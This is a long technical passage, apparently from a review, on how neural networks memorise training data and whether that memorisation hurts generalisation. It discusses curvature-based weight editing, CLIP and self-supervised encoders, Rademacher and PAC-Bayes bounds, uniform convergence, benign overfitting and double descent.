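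Models that skipped tokens had a higher held-out loss than ordinarily trained models after the same amount of text, but a similar loss once both had been trained to predict the same number of tokens, so they needed some extra training. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that skipping 2% of tokens also prevented verbatim recall in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, with benchmark scores comparable to or better than those of ordinary training.

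Yet the goldfish loss was among the methods that barely reduced memorisation in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' tests. They checked whether models assigned raised probabilities to short private details, while Hans and colleagues mainly counted long copied passages. A model that trains on most tokens of a phone number can still assign them a higher probability than it should. Whether a method reduces memorisation therefore depends on the measure, as with random-label accuracy and the memorisation score.

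### Removing weights that few texts use

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) removes memorisation from trained models using curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in some direction. The loss on a memorised passage is sensitive to weight changes in a direction particular to that passage. Averaged over many texts, the loss looks flat in these directions, because each matters to only a few texts, but stays curved in directions that many texts rely on.

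They split the weights of three layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters into components and kept those that together accounted for 60% of the average curvature. No examples of memorised text went into the calculation, although they used some to choose which layers to edit. The edit affected different abilities very differently:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
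| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia with a relevant text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

Recall fell most for rare facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. The long-tail theory would predict this, since few training texts contain a rare fact.

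The edited model mostly kept its ability to reason without numbers. However, the two gains in the table come from a set of 27 tasks, and the average score over the whole set fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. Without the two tasks that had the largest losses, which involve arithmetic and counting, the average fell by 1 point. Perplexity on ordinary text also rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit did not improve the model overall.

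The drop in arithmetic performance has no settled explanation. In one example, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may need precise mechanisms that the model uses on few texts.

A language model can recite less without losing factual recall. An older method, which learns from examples of memorised text which weights to switch off, cut recitation of training passages to 6.0% and left the trivia score at 76.6% and the maths score at 61.0%. But it removed only memorised text that resembled its examples, and the model still recited 60% of the quotations.

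The same edit did improve a vision transformer that Merullo and colleagues trained on ImageNet with 10% random labels. The share of these labels that the network reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and validation accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. A network trained on clean labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

### Encoders trained without labels

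An encoder turns an image into features, which other people then use to train a small classifier for their own task. Self-supervised training needs no labels. For example, the network may learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, or to give similar features to different crops of the same image.

Self-supervised encoders are trained without labels, so *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (Wang, Kaleem and colleagues, 2024) measures memorisation using the distance between the features of altered versions of an image. An image's memorisation score is this distance in an encoder trained without the image minus the distance in one trained with it. The images with the highest scores were atypical, like those that ordinary classifiers memorise most.

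Removing the most memorised images from CIFAR-10 and retraining the encoder lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, both on CIFAR-10 and on two other datasets, so the encoder had learned something from them that carried over to other tasks. The effect was smaller for ImageNet. Accuracy was 66.5% after removing the 20,000 most memorised images and 67.6% after removing 20,000 random ones, with an uncertainty of about one percentage point on each.

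Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce memorisation during training, but their methods had side effects that make the results hard to interpret. A penalty that pushed apart the features of altered versions of the same image lowered both memorisation and accuracy, but an encoder is useful because it gives such versions similar features. Differential privacy with ε = 20 cut the average memorisation score from 0.31 to 0.18 and accuracy from 69% to 54%. Because that privacy guarantee is so loose, the clipping and noise probably caused much of the accuracy loss.

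### Encoders trained on captions

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that an image and its caption get similar features. *Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) compares how well an image and its caption match in a model trained with the pair and in one trained without it. The most memorised pairs had vague or wrong captions. One caption writer wrote only that they could not see an image.

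Adding random noise to the caption features during training lowered memorisation and raised accuracy on ImageNet, up to a point:

| Size of the noise | Average memorisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.438 | 63.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.428 | 64.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.417 | 65.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.436 | 63.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.491 | 57.0% |
| 1.00 | 0.504 | 51.9% |

Too much noise raised memorisation and lowered accuracy. A model that learns the shared patterns badly may have to fit more pairs by rote. If so, memorisation may have fallen at moderate noise because the model learned those patterns better, and the fall need not have caused the gain.

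Results with several captions per image also suggest that accuracy does not simply follow memorisation. Using five captions equally often lowered memorisation of the most memorised fifth of the pairs and raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.9%. Choosing among the captions at random lowered that memorisation further, but accuracy was 62.4%. A larger CLIP model memorised more than the standard one (0.457) and was more accurate (67.0%).

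### Why the two kinds of encoder differ

Wrong captions are the simplest explanation. Self-supervised encoders train without labels, so they have no wrong labels to memorise. The images they memorise are mostly unusual ones, and memorising these can help with similar images. CLIP memorises both unusual images and images with bad captions, like the earlier examples of the Iron Throne and the dog labelled "chair".

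When Wang and colleagues removed the most memorised pairs from the COCO dataset and retrained CLIP, accuracy rose at first and peaked at about 100 removed pairs. Between 400 and 800 removed pairs, it fell below the accuracy after random removal. On a second dataset, it fell below that of random removal between 1,600 and 3,200 pairs. The first pairs removed were probably ones with bad captions, and the later ones unusual but useful.

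They tested this with an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 after giving 200 training images wrong labels. Accuracy again rose as the most memorised images were removed, peaking at about 200 removed. This control supports their explanation, but it also weakens their claim that CLIP differs from supervised learning in this respect, since the supervised classifier showed the same pattern once some labels were wrong.

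The studies also reduced memorisation in different ways. Adding noise to caption features works as data augmentation, while the self-supervised penalty directly opposed the training goal. The difference in results may therefore be partly due to the methods as well as the data.

### When more data can replace memorisation

Brown and colleagues showed that a learner with a single example of a cluster has to store much of that example. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* extends this result by studying how much a learner must store when it has n examples. Excess memorisation here means the information the trained model holds about its training samples beyond what it has learned about their source.

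In the main problem, a learner has to tell points in one cluster from background noise in d dimensions. Each point in the cluster is a weak copy of a hidden centre plus random noise, just strong enough that one example suffices for useful predictions. Any learner that does better than guessing by a clear margin must then store an amount of information of the order of

d / n

A rough calculation explains this. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each coordinate by a factor of √n. Suppose the learner keeps only m of the average's d coordinates and compares new points with those. The signal grows in proportion to m and the noise in proportion to √(m/n), so the signal-to-noise ratio is about √(mn/d). This is large enough when m is about d/n, so the learner can discard the other coordinates. With 10,000 dimensions, it has to store about 10,000 bits from one example, 1,000 bits from ten and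 100 bits from a hundred.

Simple methods come close to this minimum when n is at most about √d, which is 100 here. In a version with coordinates of +1 and −1, almost no excess memorisation is needed once n is somewhat above √d. In Brown and colleagues' original problem, where a cluster fixes some coordinates exactly, the requirement falls much faster, roughly as d/4ⁿ.

With more examples from the same cluster, a model can therefore reach the same accuracy with less memorisation. Repeated copies of an example don't have this effect, because they contain the same noise. Experiments are consistent with this. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models memorised less of each record when trained on more records, and Becker and colleagues' penalty helped on ImageNet only when they trained on a large part of the training set.

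The paper suggests that language models face many such problems, because they represent texts with similar meanings as nearby points, and many of these clusters have few examples. Each cluster adds to the memorisation required, and clusters with fewer examples add more. Doubling a long-tailed dataset gives existing clusters more examples but also brings in new clusters with only one. More data can therefore reduce how much a model must memorise about common kinds of text while adding new rare kinds that require memorisation.

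## Do these results contradict Rademacher-based theory?

These results do not contradict Rademacher-based theory. The theory gives an upper bound on test error, and none of the experiments found a test error above it. The experiments do contradict the expectation that less memorisation must improve test accuracy, but that expectation does not follow from the theorem. Test error can rise while its upper bound falls, and random-label accuracy is not the complexity measure in the theorem. For large networks the bound is also too high to be informative, though other bounds from classical theory do better.

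### Test error can rise while its ceiling falls

With 50,000 training samples, test error is at most training error plus Rademacher complexity plus 0.018 for at least 95% of randomly drawn training sets. The table applies this bound to an invented two-class problem.

| | Training error | Complexity | Ceiling | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0.60 | 0.618 | 0.25 |
| Penalty, same fit | 0 | 0.40 | 0.418 | 0.30 |
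| Penalty, worse fit | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.618 | 0.22 |

The theorem holds in all three rows. In the second row, the penalty lowers the upper bound on test error by 0.20, but test error itself rises by 0.05. This resembles the result on CIFAR-100, where training accuracy held steady and test accuracy fell. In the third row, training error rises as much as complexity falls, so the bound stays the same, yet test error improves, as it did on ImageNet.

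Lowering the upper bound on test error guarantees an improvement only if the new bound is below the old test error. In this example, complexity would have to fall below 0.232, meaning that the best function in the class matched fewer than 62% of the coin tosses. Zhang and colleagues put the complexity of real networks at about 1, far above that threshold. Becker and Risse write that their result challenges predictions from PAC learning theory, the framework the bound belongs to. The prediction they mean is one that people draw from the theorem but that does not follow from it.

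### One network and a class of networks

The Rademacher complexity in the theorem is a property of a whole class of functions, while random-label accuracy measures only how well a small head can predict random labels from one layer of one trained network.

Becker and colleagues checked this substitute by comparing WideResNets of different widths, and it closely tracked the networks' ability to fit random labels. But a wider network has a larger class of functions, whereas a penalty only changes which function training picks from the same class. The penalised and unpenalised runs use the same network, so every parameter setting is available in both and the complexity term is identical.

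Weight decay has the same problem, but for linear models theorists can remedy it by analysing only the functions whose weights stay below some length, since weight decay leads training to a function in that smaller class. A similar remedy for the memorisation penalty would be to analyse only the networks whose last-layer features let a head predict the random labels no better than chance. One difficulty is that the theorem requires a class fixed before anyone sees the data, but this class depends on the training pictures and their random labels.

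The smaller class might also be as complex as the original. For any set of coin tosses assigned to the training pictures, a large enough network can compute each picture's toss in its early layers and pass only the result to the last layer. The last layer then receives one of two values, which is enough to match every toss but not to identify which of 10,000 random labels a picture has. The class would then have a Rademacher complexity of 1 although its random-label accuracy is close to chance. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on the last layer moved memorisation to earlier layers, so something like this can happen in practice.

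A bound for penalised training would have to cover the functions that such training can reach in practice, which the 2021 version of the random-label paper calls effective capacity. Researchers could estimate effective capacity by training the whole network on random class labels with the penalty applied and counting how many labels it fits. Becker and colleagues came close to this when they added wrong labels to ImageNet. The penalty lowered training accuracy on the mislabelled pictures, so it probably reduced effective capacity there. However, the expectation failed on CIFAR-100, which that experiment did not use.

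### Why the ceiling can't tell a learner how much to memorise

Feldman argues that even an exact complexity term would be a poor guide to handling rare samples. In the long-tail example, 34,200 of the 50,000 training samples are singletons. About 9,200 of these come from groups common enough to matter, and 25,000 are outliers. Suppose each singleton has one of two equally likely labels, and the other samples don't help to predict it. The learner must choose between memorising each singleton's label and guessing it.

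Guessing gets half of the singletons wrong, so memorising one lowers training error by 1/(2n) on average, where n is the number of samples. It also adds at least 1/n to the complexity of the class, so the ceiling rises by at least 1/(2n). Memorising all 34,200 singletons raises it by at least 0.34. A learner that minimised the ceiling would guess on every singleton. Its test error would be about 9 points higher than necessary, because the memorised singletons give the right answer for 18% of new samples and guessing gets only half of those right. Feldman calculates that a learner that fits only half of its training labels, as pure guessing would, ends up more than 13 points worse than the best one.

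The bound fails here because it has to hold whatever the group frequencies are. The training set looks the same whether or not all the singletons are outliers, and if they are, memorising them gains nothing. Any valid bound that ignores the likely frequencies must be high enough for that case, so fitting singletons can't lower it. Bounds based on stability (a limit on how much a model changes when one sample changes) have the same defect.

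The best possible learner also has a test error above 25% in this example. Feldman notes that standard Rademacher bounds are loose by a factor of at least two, so their upper limit on the error would be above 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Rademacher bounds rely on uniform convergence, the guarantee that training and test error are close for every function in the class at once. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) describes a learning problem in which even shrinking the class to only the functions that training produces does not repair the bounds.

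Their inputs have two parts. The first is a short vector 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m for m training samples. The second consists of D random numbers with mean 0 and variance 32/D, which have nothing to do with the label. The classifier is linear, starts with all weights at 0 and takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 1. This gives the weights

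w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢ nᵢ

where nᵢ is the random part of training sample i. The weights w₁ capture the real pattern. The weights w₂ are a sum of the random parts of all the training samples, so they are a kind of record of the training set.

As an example, the table gives the classifier's output multiplied by the label for three kinds of input when m = 1,000 and D = 1,024,000. The classifier is right about an input when this product is positive.

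| Input | From w₁ | From w₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sample | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training sample | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training sample with its random part reversed in sign | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier gets every training sample right. Its error on new samples is about 0.00003, because the random part of a new sample almost never outweighs the real pattern. But if we flip the sign of the random part of every training sample, the classifier gets all of them wrong.

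This makes any uniform convergence bound almost vacuous here. The random numbers are symmetric around 0, so the reversed training set is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound may fail on an unlikely share δ of training sets, but they must be the same sets for every classifier. If δ is at most a quarter, the bound must hold on both the original and the reversed set for at least half of all training sets. At least one of these training sets produces a classifier with a test error close to 0 but an error of 1 on the reversed set. Because the bound must also hold for that classifier on the reversed set, it must allow a difference of almost 1 between test and training error, although the true difference is 0.00003.

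The standard formula for linear classifiers gives a similar answer. The weights have length 6√m and the inputs have length about 5.7, so αβ/√m is about 34. Bounds of this kind divide that by the training samples' product, which is 36, giving about 0.94. More training data does not lower this value as long as D grows in proportion.

Deleting w₂ would erase the record of the training set and leave a classifier with few weights and a tight bound. Test error would fall from 0.00003 to 0. The full classifier thus holds traces of every training sample that make the theoretical guarantee useless but hardly affect accuracy. By the memorisation score it memorises almost nothing, since it would classify each sample correctly even if that sample were left out of training.

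#### The same effect in a neural network

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained network. The two classes were points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units on m points, with m between about 4,000 and 65,000, and test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m. Then they moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points, although the new set was as likely to be drawn as the original. The network's boundary between the classes bulged around each training point, in places where new points almost never fall.

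They also computed two published bounds for five-layer networks trained on m examples from MNIST. Test error fell as m^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, test error would be about 3 times lower and the bounds more than 6 times higher. The bounds grew fastest with very small batches and behaved better with larger ones.

Their proof does not cover networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay or Becker and colleagues' penalty, so uniform convergence might still work for those networks. The proof also applies only to bounds that limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. Existing methods give such bounds, but the theorem for Rademacher complexity needs a limit in only one direction.

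### When fitting noise does little harm

Linear regression gives a clearer view of when a model can fit noise without losing accuracy. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, consider problems with more input dimensions than samples, where infinitely many weight vectors fit the noisy labels exactly. They take the shortest of these vectors. Up to constant factors, the noise adds this much to the error on new data:

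σ² × (k/n + n/R)

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, n is the number of samples, k is the number of directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and R is the effective number of remaining directions. If the inputs vary equally in all the remaining directions, R equals the number of those directions.

Suppose there are 1,000 samples, 10 important directions with a variance of 1 each, and a million minor directions with a variance of 0.00001 each. The sum is then 0.010 + 0.001, so the noise adds about 1% of its own variance to the error. With only 10,000 minor directions, it adds about 11%. The model fits each noisy label using the sample's own pattern across the minor directions. New samples have different patterns, so the memorised noise hardly affects predictions on them, as with the random part of Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier.

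This happens only when the minor directions far outnumber the samples and their total variance is small compared with the number of samples. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) adds that in linear regression the effect generally disappears if the true relationship is not linear. Feldman points out that in the problems where theorists have proved fitting noise harmless, methods that don't fit all the noise do as well or better. Benign overfitting therefore explains why memorising noise can be harmless, but it doesn't explain why memorisation would improve generalisation.

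#### Double descent

Adding capacity can also lower test error after a network has begun to fit noise. As the number of parameters grows, test error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, which researchers call double descent. The peak occurs near the size at which the model can only just fit its training set. Beyond it, many functions fit the data perfectly, and training tends to find one that generalises better.

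In this second descent, the ability to memorise stays the same or grows while test error falls. This goes against the usual advice but does not violate the bound, which is already too loose to matter. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same peak for a model of fixed size, where adding samples can raise test error by bringing the model closer to the point where it only just fits them.

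It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the effect by training ResNets for up to 4,000 passes, far longer than usual, on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), the peak is most prominent with added label noise and weaker when training stops early. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers, and that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity.

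A penalty that reduces capacity could in principle push a large network back towards the peak and make it generalise worse. This would fit the CIFAR-100 result, but the peak is weak without added wrong labels, so this effect is probably not the main explanation.

### Many functions fit the same labels

If a function class contains many functions that fit every training label, test accuracy depends on which one training finds. In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) prove that for almost any distribution whose classes are a minimum distance apart, some network with roughly √N parameters fits all N training labels but fails to generalise. They also show how to construct larger networks that fit every label and generalise, given enough data.

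Attri and Guth show that training labels can leave a network's predictions on new inputs largely undetermined. Their networks memorised the same random labels but disagreed on unseen images, and varying the starting point spread the predictions for test images evenly over the ten classes. The disagreement was even stronger when they replaced the images with random pixels. With true labels the networks mostly agreed, so when the data have a shared pattern, it largely determines how the networks treat new inputs.

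Attri and Guth point out that networks would agree on new images if they all copied the label of the nearest training image by the same measure of similarity. The networks evidently did not do this. That does not necessarily undermine the long-tail theory, which requires a memorised label to carry over to similar samples. Most CIFAR-10 test images have no near-copy in the training set, and networks could disagree about these while still agreeing on an image that closely resembles one they memorised. Comparing their predictions on near-duplicates would show whether they do.

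### Bounds that depend on the function found

Some older bounds depend on how simple the learned function is, not on the size of the hypothesis class. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that these bounds explain benign overfitting and double descent, and that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. Wilson agrees that Rademacher complexity and the VC dimension do not explain these effects.

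The bound starts with a prior, which gives each function h a probability P(h) before anyone sees the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

A natural prior gives more probability to functions that have a short description. If a trained network compresses to C bits, then log(1/P(h)) is at most C log 2 + 2 log C. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a probability distribution over many networks. For 50,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the second term in the formula is as follows:

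| Compressed size | Second term |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 |
| 166,000 bits | 1.07 |

The last row gives the space needed to store 50,000 random labels from ten classes. A network that has memorised them all can't compress much below that size, so its bound is rightly uninformative. A network that learned real patterns may compress far better and get an informative bound. The bound can therefore distinguish the two networks. Zhang and colleagues require this of any explanation of generalisation, and Rademacher complexity can't do it.

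These bounds can be fairly tight. Wilson cites one showing that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters has a CIFAR-10 test error of at most 16.6%. Wilson also says that other bounds give informative limits for language models with billions of parameters.

#### A preference for simple functions

Wilson's main example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie near a straight line, the model uses the first two terms and keeps the other coefficients close to 0. If the data are pure noise, it uses the high powers and fits every point. The class of functions is the same in both cases and can match any labels. The model generalises because the penalty favours simple functions among those that fit, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. According to Wilson, larger neural networks often have a stronger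 bias of this kind, because their trained weights compress to a smaller size.

On this account, a memorisation penalty should help when it leads training to a simpler function that fits the data about as well. Removing details of individual pictures from one layer may not make the function simpler, since the network may perform the same computation in earlier layers. Comparing the compressed sizes of networks trained with and without the penalty would test this.

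#### Where these bounds fall short

Compression bounds also penalise memorising useful rare samples. When the second term is 0.15, one extra bit raises it by about 0.000023, while one more correct training label lowers training error by only 0.00002. Storing a label from ten classes takes more than three bits, so a network that leaves singletons unfitted would have the lowest bound. Feldman's objection therefore applies here as well.

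Nagarajan and Kolter argue that PAC-Bayes bounds also become almost useless for their linear classifier. Its w₂ consists of a million random numbers, which cannot be compressed. Deleting them gives a good bound for a different classifier, and no uniform bound can extend that guarantee to the original. Wilson's examples show that many real networks compress well, so the two positions are compatible. Whether such a bound explains a network's accuracy depends on how much of its stored information can be discarded.

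### Which measures predict test accuracy?

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings to test how well more than 40 complexity measures predict generalisation. Some measures failed, surprisingly, while others looked promising.

However, an average over many networks can hide serious failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with 1.6 million comparisons. Each comparison tested whether a measure and the generalisation gap changed in the same direction. Every measure had at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction. On SVHN alone, some measures were reliable in 90% of conditions.

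Combining measures may explain generalisation better than using one alone. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pairs, each combining a complexity measure with a measure of sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Well-chosen pairs explained generalisation well in a range of settings, but some failures remained.

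Unsurprisingly, then, random-label accuracy alone did not predict how the memorisation penalty would affect test accuracy. The experiments on measures also mostly concern the generalisation gap, which can shrink without test accuracy rising.

### What would show that memorisation is the cause?

Rademacher bounds don't show whether memorisation causes poor generalisation. Finding more memorisation in less accurate networks doesn't show this either, because scarce data, wrong labels and long training can each change both. Suppose networks trained on 5,000 pictures reach 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy, with an average memorisation score of 0.40. Networks trained on 50,000 pictures reach 100% and 80%, with an average score of 0.20. Memorisation and test error are perfectly correlated across the two groups, but the lack of data could have caused both the higher memorisation and the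 extra errors in the first group.

#### Two ways to lower the memorisation score

"Reducing memorisation" can also mean two different things. The Iron Throne had a memorisation score of 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90. One way to lower this to 0.40 is to teach the network more about unusual chairs from other pictures, so that it classifies the Iron Throne correctly 60% of the time without having trained on it. This improves accuracy on similar new chairs. Another way is to stop the network from fitting the picture, so that it classifies it correctly only half the time after training on it. If the long-tail theory is right, this lowers accuracy on similar new chairs.

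Both changes reduce the score by the same amount but have opposite effects on test accuracy, so anyone who claims that less memorisation causes better generalisation needs to specify which change they mean. Better features and more data mostly raise held-out accuracy, while penalties, early stopping and differential privacy mostly limit how closely the network fits its training data.

#### What each experiment can identify

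The experiments differ in what else changes along with memorisation, and so in what they can identify.

| Experiment | What else changes | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing networks of different sizes | Features and capacity | A correlation |
| Training on less data | Coverage of each class, number of training steps | Whether a penalty's effect depends on the amount of data |
| Adding wrong labels | Fewer correct labels | The cost of fitting wrong labels |
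| Stopping training early | How well the network learns shared patterns | The best training length |
| Deleting memorised samples | Everything else the network learns from them | The value of those samples |
| Penalising memorisation | Learning rate, features | The effect of the whole penalty |
| Switching off memorisation neurons after training | Any shared patterns those neurons hold | The effect of what those neurons store |

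Experiments with randomly assigned wrong labels give the clearest answer, because a network can fit such labels only by memorising them. If a method lowers training accuracy on the wrong labels but keeps it high on the correct ones, it has almost by definition reduced the harmful memorisation. These experiments do not test the memorisation of correct labels, which make up most of a normal dataset.

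Experiments that vary the amount of data are harder to interpret. Becker and colleagues kept the number of passes fixed on their ImageNet subsets, but the number of passes a network needs to memorise its data depends on the size of the dataset. Attri and Guth fitted the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy with the curve a + b/n, where n is the number of training pictures. For random labels on their small networks, a was about 35 and b about 75,000, so a network would need about 59 passes for 3,125 pictures and 36 for 50,000. With true labels, it would need about 34 and 12 passes. A fixed number of passes therefore leaves networks at different stages of memorisation. Repeating the subset experiment with a fixed number of training steps, and again with training until each network reached the same training accuracy, would show how much the result depends on fixing the number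 of passes.

Training length is ambiguous in the same way. In Becker and Risse's unpenalised run, memorisation continued late in training without visible harm, but when many labels are wrong, longer training lowers test accuracy. Stopping early prevents this drop, but it also cuts short the learning of rare, correctly labelled samples, which happens at about the same stage.

A penalty on memorisation shows how memorisation affects test accuracy only if the penalty does not affect accuracy in any other way. The 2024 penalty does not meet this condition because it also acts like a higher learning rate, and it is unclear whether the 2026 penalty does. Researchers can still check whether accuracy changes consistently with the amount of memorisation removed. If reducing memorisation caused the gain on ImageNet, larger reductions should bring larger gains, up to a point, and different methods that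 remove the same amount should bring similar gains.

Becker and colleagues' results on clean ImageNet labels do not follow this pattern. Extra heads raised test accuracy without removing more memorisation, and penalising every layer removed the most memorisation without raising test accuracy. With wrong labels, the pattern holds for both established regularisers and the penalty.
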